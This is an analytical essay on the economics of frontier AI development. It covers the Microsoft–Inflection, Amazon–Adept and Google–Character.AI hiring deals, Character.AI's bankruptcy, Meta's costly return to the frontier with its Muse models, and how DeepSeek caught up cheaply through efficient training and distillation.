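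Inflection's new chief executive, Sean White, turned what was left of the company towards custom models for businesses. Microsoft hosted Inflection's existing model on its cloud, according to Fierce Network's *Microsoft forms new AI division led by Inflection, DeepMind cofounder*. In August 2024 Inflection said it would limit free use of Pi because its chips were under strain.

Adept trained models to operate ordinary office software for a user. It had trouble getting a product to market, and by May 2024 it was looking for a buyer. Maginative's *Amazon Hires Adept AI Founders, Licenses Their Tech* attributes this to the rising cost of training and running models and to competition from the largest technology companies. Amazon hired chief executive David Luan, four other co-founders and much of the staff, and licensed Adept's models and datasets. AWSInsider's *Amazon Snags Adept Execs* (2024)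 reports that about 20 employees remained. The remaining employees said they would work only on software agents, according to *Amazon Onboards Adept*.

Character.AI's users chat with invented characters and imitations of famous people. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had both worked at Google, where Shazeer helped invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They wanted to build much more than entertainment. Goldman (2024) recalls in *Google’s hiring of Character.AI’s founders* that Shazeer said new models would bring the company closer to artificial general intelligence.

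Most of the people who followed the founders back to Google had trained models or worked on voice. Character.AI said the deal would free resources for its products and for post-training, the further training that adapts a finished model. It also wanted "the flexibility to use our own or externally available LLMs", according to CRN's *Google Gets Character.AI Co-founders In New Deal*. Karandeep Anand, who became chief executive in June 2025, said the company "gave up" on its founders' aspirations, according to Futurism's *Billion-Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI*.

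Of the three, Inflection was the clearest loss to frontier competition, because its general-purpose model was broadly comparable with many competitors' models when the company left the race. Adept and Character.AI also wanted to compete at the frontier, but there is less evidence that their models were close to the best.

### How a licence-and-hire deal works

The Inflection deal is the best documented because the UK's Competition and Markets Authority published its full decision, *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). Microsoft began by offering jobs to Inflection's employees. It then paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology, which Inflection still owned and could license to others. In return for a further payment, Inflection and its shareholders gave up any claims against Microsoft over the hiring. Microsoft also increased an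 existing line of credit and agreed to lend some of the engineers back to Inflection.

The licence fee goes to the start-up, which can pass it on to its investors. Inflection repaid some of its investors this way. Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft said the payment was needed to repay them in full and to prevent lawsuits over trade secrets. But Microsoft's $650 million payment was 43% of the $1.5 billion Inflection had raised, so repaying every investor in full would also have required money Inflection had not yet spent.

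Character.AI's investors had their shares bought out, according to Bloomberg's *Character.AI Co-Founders Hired by Google in Licensing Deal* (2024). The remaining employees then took ownership of the company, as PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* reported. It had millions of users but no longer had the researchers who had built its models.

A deal of this kind can be much quicker than buying a whole company, which requires the buyer to examine and then take on its products, contracts and debts. Speed matters because a model can be out of date in months and researchers can resign at any time. Microsoft told the UK regulator that it had no use for a second chatbot, Pi's users or another brand, because it already had Copilot.

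The parties may also avoid a merger review. In the United States, companies must notify the antitrust agencies of a large purchase and usually wait 30 days before completing it. Hiring people and taking a non-exclusive licence generally do not trigger that requirement. Many people in the industry regarded the three deals as effectively acquisitions, according to OODA Loop's *Struggling AI Startups Look for a Bailout From Big Tech* (2024). Microsoft denied choosing this structure to keep regulators from blocking its deal.

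### Whether hiring a team is a merger

The UK competition authority can review a deal only if two "enterprises" cease to be distinct. Microsoft argued that it had acquired no enterprise and had only hired people in a competitive labour market. It said that Inflection's employees had resigned individually, that no minimum number had to accept its job offers, and that Inflection had kept its products and intellectual property.

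The Competition and Markets Authority disagreed. It reasoned that the team is the core of such a business, because a model soon becomes obsolete without the people who develop it. Microsoft had acquired almost the whole team, already used to working together, and a licence to everything the team had made. The team then continued much of its consumer work at Microsoft. The authority concluded that the team and its know-how would have counted as an enterprise even without the licence.

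The UK's Competition and Markets Authority cleared Microsoft's deal with Inflection because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had a very small share of UK chatbot visits and had failed to build or keep its audience. Rivals could easily copy Pi's features, and none of the business customers who had looked at Inflection's models found them more attractive than established alternatives.

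*UK Regulator Deems Microsoft and Inflection AI's Partnership a Merger* (Jackson, 2024) points out that the ruling allows UK regulators to investigate similar deals. But the authority opened its formal inquiry on July 16, 2024, almost four months after Microsoft announced the hires, and cleared the deal on September 4. Unwinding it would have meant removing people from jobs they had held for months. The US Federal Trade Commission also opened an investigation into the deal.

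Despite this scrutiny, Google made its deal with Character.AI 17 days after the UK inquiry opened. By 2025, PYMNTS had counted at least six such deals since early 2024. Reviewing deals one at a time is also poorly suited to stopping them. A start-up that agrees to give up its founders is often struggling already, so losing it as a competitor will seldom reduce competition much, even if a series of deals moves many of the best researchers into a few large companies.

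### Why start-ups run out of time sooner

A start-up that spends $100 million on training this year will need $350 million next year if its costs grow 3.5-fold a year, about the rate for frontier models. Even if the first model earns back its cost, the company must raise another $250 million before it knows whether the second will sell. If the second model also earns back its cost, the company must raise a further $875 million the year after.

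If investors value the company at $1 billion before they put in new money, the existing owners will give up 20% of the company in the first of these rounds. If the valuation has not changed by the second round, they will give up 47% of their remaining stake. A start-up in this position therefore needs its valuation to keep rising, even when every model breaks even.

Character.AI's valuation stopped rising within months:

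| Date | Character.AI's finances |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | Raises $150 million at a $1 billion valuation, with no revenue |
| September 2023 | Reportedly discusses a round at over $5 billion, which never happens |
| 2024 | Spends an average of $13.8 million a month on compute |
| August 2024 | Makes its deal with Google |

At the 2024 rate, the whole $150 million would have paid for less than 11 months of compute, with nothing left for salaries.

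Losing staff can make the problem worse. Start-ups pay researchers partly in shares, which become less appealing when the next funding round looks doubtful, and a large company can offer cash and more chips. Each departure makes the start-up harder to fund, which gives the remaining researchers another reason to leave. Amazon can lose researchers too, but it can pay for replacements without first persuading outside investors that the project will survive.

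A company can stay in the race without another business, though. OpenAI and Anthropic began without one and have stayed because investors kept funding them. Even some weak businesses could still raise money in mid-2024. Goldman notes that Cohere raised $500 million despite doubts about its revenue, and Mistral raised $645 million despite modest sales. Inflection had raised far more than either of those rounds and left anyway, so a shortage of users probably mattered as much as a shortage of funds.

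### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI was still unprofitable after giving up its own models. It looked for a buyer or new funding in 2025. On October 12, 2026, it filed for Chapter 11, the US bankruptcy procedure that lets a company keep operating under court supervision. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds".

Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) draws on 404 Media's reporting to summarise what chief executive Colin Adams told the court. The company had cut costs by using cheaper chips and adapting open-weight models instead of developing its own. Its monthly compute bill fell from $13.8 million in 2024 to $10 million in 2025 and about $7 million in the first eight months of 2026. But total revenue, including advertising, never exceeded $5.3 million a month. Many employees quit because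 they doubted that the company would last.

*Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Character.AI told the court that legal costs contributed to its bankruptcy, but that the business was unsustainable even without them. The company's finances support this claim. Compute and salaries came to about $9.5 million a month in 2026. Even with peak revenue and no legal bills, the company would have lost about $4.2 million a month.

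The same figures put a rough limit on the legal costs. By August the company was losing $8–9 million a month, and

other costs = loss + revenue − compute − salaries.

Revenue was at most $5.3 million, so spending on everything besides compute and salaries was at most about $4–5 million a month. Legal bills therefore account for at most about half of the loss, and probably less, because that spending also included offices, marketing and other expenses.

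However, lawsuits can do damage beyond legal bills. Families accused Character.AI's chatbots of driving teenagers to self-harm and suicide, and the company settled several of these cases in early 2026. Such claims could put off investors, advertisers and buyers. They also resulted partly from the company's choice to offer emotionally intimate chatbots, which were popular with children. Some employees had worried about the chatbots' effect on children before the Google deal. The company also waited until mid-2025 to introduce advertising in its app, although most of its users paid nothing.

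Koebler calls Character.AI's bankruptcy one of the first dominoes to fall in an AI bubble. The bankruptcy is weak evidence about frontier development, because the company had left the race two years earlier and by 2026 was mainly paying to run models for its users. But it shows that a company can stop paying to train models and still fail because each conversation costs more than it earns.

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a new company backed by the investment firm Octave Advisors, won Character.AI's app, brand and AI models at the December auction with a bid of over $32 million. About $24.7 million of that was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property and for certain legal claims.

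Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that forty-two state attorneys general had tried to block the sale over children's privacy. The winning bidder will not receive the accounts of users under 18, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The court will consider both sales on December 7 and 8. The bids total about $52 million, or 2% of what Google's deal was worth in 2024.

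## How Meta fell behind and returned

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, fell behind in AI in 2025, a year after Inflection, Adept and Character.AI left the race. Meta kept training models, so it stayed in the race, and within about a year it was competing with the leaders again. But catching up cost many times more than those three start-ups had raised.

### From Llama to Muse

Meta released its first Llama model in 2023, and Llama became one of the most widely used families of open-weight models. Llama 4, released in April 2025, was a public disappointment. A Meta insider told Big Technology that the company had started Llama 4 without the exploratory research that other labs had continued. That left Meta behind on reasoning models and on "mixture of experts" designs, which use only part of the model at a time.

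Most of a leading developer's research compute goes to work outside the final training runs, so a company can save a lot by doing less of that work. It can still release good models until the leaders adopt a method it hasn't explored.

The insider said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had seen AI as one bet among many but had now decided that the whole company depended on it. In June 2025 he reorganised all of Meta's AI work, as Goldman (2025) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*. He put it under Alexandr Wang, a co-founder of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. The new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, released its first model, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026, and three updates by early September.

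Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, followed on October 12. Meta says in *Muse Wonder* (2026) that the models lead on "personal and professional agents". Wang called them "true frontier models, competitive with the best models in the world" (Fried, 2026, *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*).

### How close Meta has come

The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines results in coding, science, office work and general knowledge into an Intelligence Index. Muse Spark ranked fourth when it was released, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026). Judging by the index, Meta had almost caught up by the time it launched Muse Wonder Full. That model scored 56 at launch, two points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and three ahead of GPT-6 Astra, according to Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026).

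Two weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the index's tests with harder ones. Tests with private questions or answers, which developers can't train their models on, now make up 60% of the index. Muse Wonder scored 44 on the new version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). The table compares Muse Wonder with other models, all at their highest effort setting.

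| Model | Developer | Score | Cost per test task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 55 | $1.27 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 44 | $6.95 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | 36 | $0.41 |
| Muse Ember | Meta | 36 | $0.14 |

Muse Wonder was 14 points behind the leader. Muse Wonder Full should be closer, but it was probably still at least eight points behind, because Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50. GPT-6 Astra gained four points and Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58 after the change in tests. But Muse Spark 1.3, which ranked third in September with 62 according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026), now scores 37.

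The new index only partly supports Meta's claim to lead on agents. Muse Wonder Full scores highest on a test of reasoning about professional documents, but Gemini 4 Argon leads on automating office software, with 78% to Muse Wonder's 68%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads on longer office tasks. None of the nine tests measures memory across conversations, which Meta presents as one of Muse Wonder's main strengths.

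Price is a bigger problem for Muse Wonder. GPT-6.1 Sol scores 11 points higher and costs less than a fifth as much per task, so few customers comparing the two on general ability would choose Muse Wonder. Meta does much better with cheap models. Muse Ember matches Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost.

In July, Muse Spark 1.1 was level with GPT-5.4, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026). OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 before the first Muse Spark appeared in April, so Meta was at least three months behind. Meta is still a frontier developer by the Frontier Model Forum's definition, although it has not caught up with the leaders.

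### What the return cost

Meta brought in Wang through a deal valued at $14 billion, according to Core Memory's *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck*. The deal also gave Meta a 49% stake in Scale AI, so the $14 billion was not just for hiring him. Kahn (2026) reports that Meta spent billions of dollars on staff and equipment for the new lab before it released anything.

Data centres and chips cost far more. Meta reported about $72 billion of capital spending for 2025, and in January 2026 it forecast $115–135 billion for 2026. Some of that money goes to the systems that choose posts and advertisements, so the totals overstate the cost of returning to the frontier. Meta trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a data centre of about one gigawatt. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for a typical site of that size, Prometheus would have cost about $38 billion.

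Meta's return was quick for such a large project. Muse Spark came out a little over nine months after the June 2025 reorganisation, and Muse Wonder more than 15 months after it. Meta counts 14 months, from the start of what it calls a "ground-up overhaul" of its AI work. Customers had no new Meta model for the year between Llama 4 and Muse Spark.

### Paying before the models existed

Zuckerberg and Wang described their largest decision in Cheeky Pint's *Muse Wonder* (2026), a podcast interview with Stripe co-founder John Collison. Zuckerberg said that at the end of 2025 they were excited about the lab's progress but had not yet seen the models. He was about to spend "like $100 billion, $200 billion", and he asked Wang whether he was sure it would work.

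*A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) traces Zuckerberg's trust in Wang to a phone call and a written proposal. It also reports that Meta's finance chief warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

Waiting for better evidence would also have left Meta with less compute for later models, because data centres take a long time to build and Muse Spark's results didn't arrive until April. Meta might then have had to rent compute at short notice and at higher prices, as Anthropic did.

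Meta also had some evidence to go on, since it could use scaling laws to project a large model's loss from the losses of smaller ones. It describes each Muse release as a step on a "scaling ladder". But a company can't use a scaling law to predict whether anyone will pay for the larger model.

The bet also looks less reckless once the resale value of the chips comes in. Suppose Meta spends $100 billion and ends up $60 billion ahead if the models succeed. If they fail, it recovers $60 billion by renting out or selling the equipment, and so loses $40 billion. The bet breaks even when

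p × $60 billion = (1 − p) × $40 billion,

where p is the chance of success. That gives p = 40%. If the equipment had no other use, Meta would lose the whole $100 billion in the bad case and would need a 62.5% chance of success. SpaceX's rental income suggests that the first case was more realistic in 2026. In an industry-wide slump, though, the models and the resale value could fail together.

### Why Meta stopped giving its best models away

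Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that selling access to models was not Meta's business. Muse Spark was the first Meta model without open weights, and in July 2026 Meta began charging developers for access, as *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports. Muse Spark 1.1 cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. Muse Wonder costs $4 per million input tokens. Only subscribers to Meta's coding tool can use Muse Wonder Full.

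It is hard to charge much for a model whose weights are public, because any cloud company can run it without having paid to train it. Competition between cloud companies then pushes the price towards the cost of running the model. Meta could accept this while Llama was fairly cheap and brought indirect benefits, such as outside developers improving its tools. Those benefits would have to be enormous to justify spending $100 billion.

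Meta would also struggle to cover that sum through direct sales. To recover $100 billion over five years, it needs $20 billion a year, or about 83 million subscribers paying $20 a month, even if running the models cost nothing. But Meta took in about $201 billion in 2025, nearly all from advertising, so a 10% increase in advertising sales would bring in about as much. Most of the return will probably have to come from advertising. Closed weights protect advertising income less than they protect direct sales, since a rival that copied the model would still lack Meta's users.

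Meta may have had other reasons to close its models. It says it strengthened Muse Wonder's safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, and people who download a model can often remove such safeguards. Wang told Fried that Meta was "still committed to open source", but the company has not said whether it will release the weights of Muse Wonder, which customers might pay for. It has released those of Muse Glimmer, a small model that earns it little. Muse Glimmer scores 6 on the new index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer*, while the median for open models of similar size is 12.

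### Whether AI will be winner-take-all

In the October interview, Zuckerberg and Wang also argued that no single AI developer will end up with nearly the whole market. That view suits Meta, which has just spent so much to catch up.

In explaining why Meta builds its own models, Zuckerberg says that different products need different mixes of skills. For example, Meta trains Muse to be a personal agent, so it puts extra work into Muse's understanding of images and video. If customers differ enough in what they want, several developers can each be the best choice for some of them.

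The new index gives this some support, because five developers each have a model that leads at least one of its nine tests. But Anthropic and OpenAI together lead six of the nine. Meta's own research also weakens the premise. Muse Wonder Full did better than Meta expected on tasks it wasn't trained for, and Meta credits the larger underlying model. If making a model larger improves it at everything, the developer with the most compute could lead in many specialities at once.

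The conclusion also requires that followers can catch up before a leader's advantage becomes permanent. Meta's return is good evidence for this, and other developers caught up too. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted six developers with models scoring above 50, up from two in early June, and the top three models came from three different developers. By late October, the top five models came from only two developers. The harder tests may have exposed a gap that already existed, but either way, reaching a high score on one set of tests is easier than staying close to the leaders.

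A company that catches up today could still fall behind again if AI begins to speed up its own development, as Anthropic expects it may. The leader could then use its models to widen its lead with each generation. Meta's recovery is little evidence either way, because a large team of newly hired people did the work. The case against a single winner is weakest here, and nobody can yet test whether a leader would pull away like this.

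Finally, customers must be willing to use a model that isn't the best. Meta has an unusual advantage here. Its assistant already had almost a billion monthly users in April 2025, when Zuckerberg spoke to Patel, and many people will use whatever assistant is in an app they already have open. Collison said third-party reports suggested Muse might be the fastest-growing AI app so far. But if access to users matters this much, companies that already have billions of users have an advantage, and the market could end up concentrated among a different group of companies.

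Zuckerberg made a related argument in August in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, which calls a "balance of power" the foundation of safety. He also wrote that relying on an extreme concentration of power to keep AI safe was "inherently problematic", according to *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026). These are reasons to want many developers, but they do not make it more likely that many will survive.

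The argument makes a single winner look unlikely in the next few years, but it doesn't rule out a market with only two or three developers.

### Who else could do the same

Meta fell behind and returned, but few companies could copy what it did. It made about $83 billion in operating profit in 2025, so it could pay for a year of rebuilding without first convincing new investors. It already had chips, data centres and researchers, and its apps gave its model users before anyone had chosen it for its quality. When Inflection's Pi struggled, the company had a good research team and some chips, but it lacked Meta's profits, data centres and existing users.

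Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Google have resources comparable to Meta's. Whether such companies return after falling behind depends mostly on whether they choose to, so the possibility of a return can hold down the leaders' prices even while a company is behind. A company that had disbanded its research team would find it harder to return than Meta did, and the cost of returning determines whether a company can safely leave and wait.

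Meta's spending and staff got it close to the frontier but not into the lead. More than a year after the reorganisation, its best models still trailed those of Anthropic and OpenAI, and Anthropic had started with far less money than Meta. Meta's advertising profits let it stay close with a model that might not earn enough to support a company with nothing else to sell.

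## How DeepSeek caught up at lower cost

Meta spent tens of billions of dollars to get back near the frontier. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab funded by the hedge fund High-Flyer, got close in January 2025 with a model whose final training runs cost about $6 million. That figure excludes most of DeepSeek's spending, but it still costs much less to follow the leading labs than to be one of them.

### What the $5.6 million covers

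DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model, in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, less than a month later. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) estimates the cost of V3's final training run by multiplying the hours used on Nvidia H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) uses the same method for R1.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
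|---|---|---|
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1, including a trial version and training data | 147,000 | $294,000 |

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* puts R1's cost at under $6 million, but V3 accounts for 95% of that. R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on competition mathematics (79.8% against 79.2%) but did much worse on short factual questions (30% against 47%).

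The number of GPU-hours DeepSeek reported for V3 is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to the model's size and training data and predicted about 2.5 million hours. That estimate covers only the final training run, not what DeepSeek spent before it. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets*, points out that DeepSeek reported most of its own cost figures and that later analyses raised doubts about them.

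DeepSeek says the V3 total excludes earlier research and experiments. Final training runs used 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and an estimated 22.6% of MiniMax's. If V3's share was between those two, the research compute behind it cost $25–58 million. DeepSeek also tested R1's training method on a smaller model first, and the $294,000 excludes that work.

Staff costs are also missing. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts junior researchers' pay at DeepSeek at $100,000–200,000 a year. The company had about 300 employees in 2026, so paying each of them $150,000 would cost $45 million a year.

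DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster of 2,048 chips. If each chip cost $30,000, which is a rough guess, the chips alone cost about $61 million. Training V3 took only 57 days, so only part of that cost should be counted toward V3. But a company that buys its chips needs the full amount before it can start training.

### What DeepSeek has released since

DeepSeek updated V3 several times in 2025. The last update, V3.2, came in December, and DeepSeek (2025) described it as "reasoning-first" and built for agents. The company released a preview of V4 in April 2026 and the finished V4-Pro in August.

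V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which it uses 49 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Judging by those numbers, its main training run took about three times as much compute as V3's. At V3's cost per unit of compute, the run would have cost about $16 million.

In September DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) reports that anyone may download the model and use it commercially. DeepSeek charges $0.60 per million output tokens outside peak hours.

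The company's total spending has risen much faster than the estimated cost of its training runs. DeepSeek spent about 11 billion yuan (roughly $1.6 billion) on AI infrastructure in the first seven months of 2026, compared with 1.2 billion yuan in all of 2025, according to figures from The Information cited in *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱* (黄, 2026). The 2026 figure is about 100 times the $16 million estimate for V4-Pro. The two aren't directly comparable, since some of the money bought chips that DeepSeek will use for years to train and run models, but the V4-Pro estimate still greatly understates the cost of operating the company.

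### Why following costs less

A follower knows that the leader's result is possible. Suppose a lab has ten ideas, each costs $20 million to test, and at most one will work. If one does, the lab spends $110 million on average to find it, and if none does, it loses $200 million. A follower that has seen a rival succeed no longer risks testing all ten ideas and finding that none works. If it also learns which idea worked, it spends only $20 million.

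OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024 and published little about its training. DeepSeek had released a small reasoning model by November 20. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a repeating cycle in which a leading lab jumps ahead and others then work out and reproduce the key advances.

A follower can get some answers from published research instead of working them out itself. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 22 tokens per parameter, close to the ratio of 20 that DeepMind researchers had recommended in 2022. DeepSeek also publishes its own methods, so the leaders can copy them. For this reason, Epoch AI doubts that copying helps followers much more than it helps leaders.

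DeepSeek also developed better algorithms. To train a reasoning model, a developer has it attempt problems and rewards the attempts that succeed. The usual method needs a second model, often about as large as the first, to estimate how well an attempt should do. DeepSeek's method, called GRPO, instead has the model answer each question several times and compares the answers with one another:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.

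If one answer in four is correct and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58, so training makes the model more likely to reason as it did in the correct answer. DeepSeek saves the memory and compute that the second model would have needed.

Chips get cheaper as well. The performance a dollar buys has been growing by about 49% a year, so a company that buys six months later pays about 18% less for the same compute. DeepSeek got less of this benefit than most, because US export rules kept it from buying Nvidia's best chips. It used the H800, a version for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. DeepSeek made up for some of this by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and run faster, and by having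 chips keep calculating while they exchanged data.

V3's architecture probably saved more than any of this. It is a mixture of experts that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Training compute is roughly

6 × parameters used per token × training tokens,

which gives 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations for V3. Using every parameter for every token would have taken 18 times as much. A model trained that way would also have been better, though, so the real saving is smaller than 18-fold.

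### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It has the teacher answer a large number of prompts and throws out the answers it can tell are wrong. The student then works through the remaining answers token by token, giving a probability to each possible next token. Training adjusts its parameters to make the teacher's actual choice more likely, by reducing

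loss = −log(probability the student gave the teacher's token).

If that probability rises from 10% to 50%, the loss on the token falls from 2.3 to 0.7. A full worked solution may contain thousands of tokens, so the student learns much more from it than from the final answer alone.

Distillation takes little data. DeepSeek distilled R1 into six smaller models from Alibaba and Meta using about 800,000 examples, or 4.3 billion tokens. V3's main training used over 3,000 times as many tokens. The 32-billion-parameter model solved 72.6% of the problems on a mathematics competition, compared with R1's 79.8%. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved only 28.9%.

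A developer that owns the teacher can also train the student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible token. For V4, DeepSeek first trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding. It then had a single student write its own answers and trained it to match the specialists' probabilities at each step. This training targeted mistakes the student actually made, which training on a teacher's finished text can't do.

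A student model can learn only what the teacher model's answers reveal. It doesn't get the teacher's training data or the results of failed experiments, and it learns little about tasks the prompts didn't cover. If it is much smaller than the teacher, it may also lack the capacity for everything the teacher learned. Copying alone will not make it better than the teacher, and Epoch AI expects companies that follow the leaders to need to do their own large-scale trial-and-error training for their models to reason well across many kinds of task.

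In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used that kind of training on a trial version of R1. They gave it no worked solutions and rewarded it only for correct final answers in the required format. Its score on the same competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### The accusations of unauthorised distillation

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. In an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek said that the web pages in V3's training data included answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it had not added them intentionally. In early 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. DeepSeek's appendix does not address that accusation, because it was about V3 and R1.

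Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing the training data, and both sides have a stake in the outcome. The trial version of R1 is good evidence that DeepSeek did not need a rival's worked solutions to build a reasoning model. It is weaker evidence about V3, which may have learned something from answers from OpenAI's models that were on the web.

MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, according to Epoch AI, over 20 times what DeepSeek used to distill R1. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The leaders could reduce that saving by keeping their best models to themselves or offering them only to chosen customers.

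### What a delay is worth

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a follower t years behind pays

follower's share of the leader's cost = r<sup>−t</sup>.

For years the usual estimate of r was about three. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that put it at three or four. If r is three, a follower six months behind the leader pays 58% of the leader's cost and would have to wait 25 months to pay a tenth. A follower that matched the leader within six months for a tenth of the cost would need another source of savings.

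The newest estimate is much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. At tenfold, a company six months behind the leader would pay 32% of what the leader paid.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Follower's share after 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
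| 2-fold | 71% | 50% |
| 3-fold | 58% | 33% |
| 10-fold | 32% | 10% |
| 50-fold | 14% | 2% |

Nobody knows the rate precisely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a range of 2× to 6× per year from a 2024 study, while *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute that studies AI risk, suggests the rate might be 60×. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found a median of about 10×, but from so little data that it calls the method "quite unreliable".

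The higher rate leaves less for other sources to explain, partly because it already includes some of them. Epoch AI thinks much of the progress comes from better training data, including text generated by other models. Multiplying a tenfold yearly saving by a separate saving from distillation would therefore count some of the same gain twice.

DeepSeek's costs look less extraordinary against these rates. Taboga cites an estimate of $79 million for the compute that trained GPT-4, about 14 times V3's cost. GPT-4 came out 21 months before V3. Over that time, even the old threefold yearly rate would cut the cost by a factor of 6.8, and cheaper chips would halve it again, for a total factor of about 14. V3 was also the better model, so DeepSeek beat the old rate, but most of the gap was to be expected after 21 months.

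R1 is harder to explain this way. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's compute, though its figure for o1 is a guess that assumes OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. GPT-4o came out eight months before R1, and a tenfold fall in that time equals about 32-fold a year, towards the top of Epoch AI's range. If the guess is right, DeepSeek was probably more efficient than OpenAI and didn't just benefit from starting later.

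### Whether followers make leading pointless

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues that DeepSeek matched a new model within months for a fraction of the cost. If rivals can do this, companies may have less reason to pay to build a new model first.

Whether the leader makes a profit on a new model depends mainly on how many months pass before a follower matches it. Suppose the model costs $10 billion and sells for 18 months. It earns $1.5 billion a month above running costs until it is matched, and $0.3 billion a month afterward. With a six-month lead it earns $12.6 billion in total and makes a profit, but with a three-month lead it earns $9 billion and makes a loss. The leader breaks even with a lead of just under four months.

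Whether following is profitable also depends on the follower's cost. Suppose the follower also earns $0.3 billion a month. If it arrives after six months, it takes in $3.6 billion. That covers its costs if it pays 32% of the leader's bill, but not if it pays 58%, so following looks far more profitable under the newer estimate of progress. If it arrives after three months, it takes in $4.5 billion but pays $5.6 billion, or 56% of the leader's bill, even at the tenfold rate. A follower that has to make a profit therefore does better to stay some months behind, which protects the leader. Followers with patient backers or other reasons to release models may not wait.

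Followers have mostly taken long enough to catch up that the leaders still gained some benefit from being ahead. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14. DeepSeek estimated that V4 was three to six months behind in reasoning. Customers also don't switch as soon as a cheaper model of equal quality appears. Taboga reports that use of closed models kept growing in the 18 months after R1, and credits advantages such as distribution, trust and the cost of switching.

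So far, followers have shortened the time a leader has to earn back its costs, but leading is still worthwhile. The threat to leaders would be much more serious if followers caught up within two or three months.

### What would happen if the leaders stopped

If the leaders stopped, followers could keep improving for a while by copying what the leaders had already released. After that, they would have no proof that the next idea worked and no stronger model's outputs to train on, so they would have to pay for their own failed experiments.

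DeepSeek has shown it can develop new methods. With an input of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs only 27% as much compute per token as V3.2, even though it uses more parameters for each one. But a lab with little compute may be unable to make the biggest advances. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the largest past advances took a great deal of compute to develop and test.

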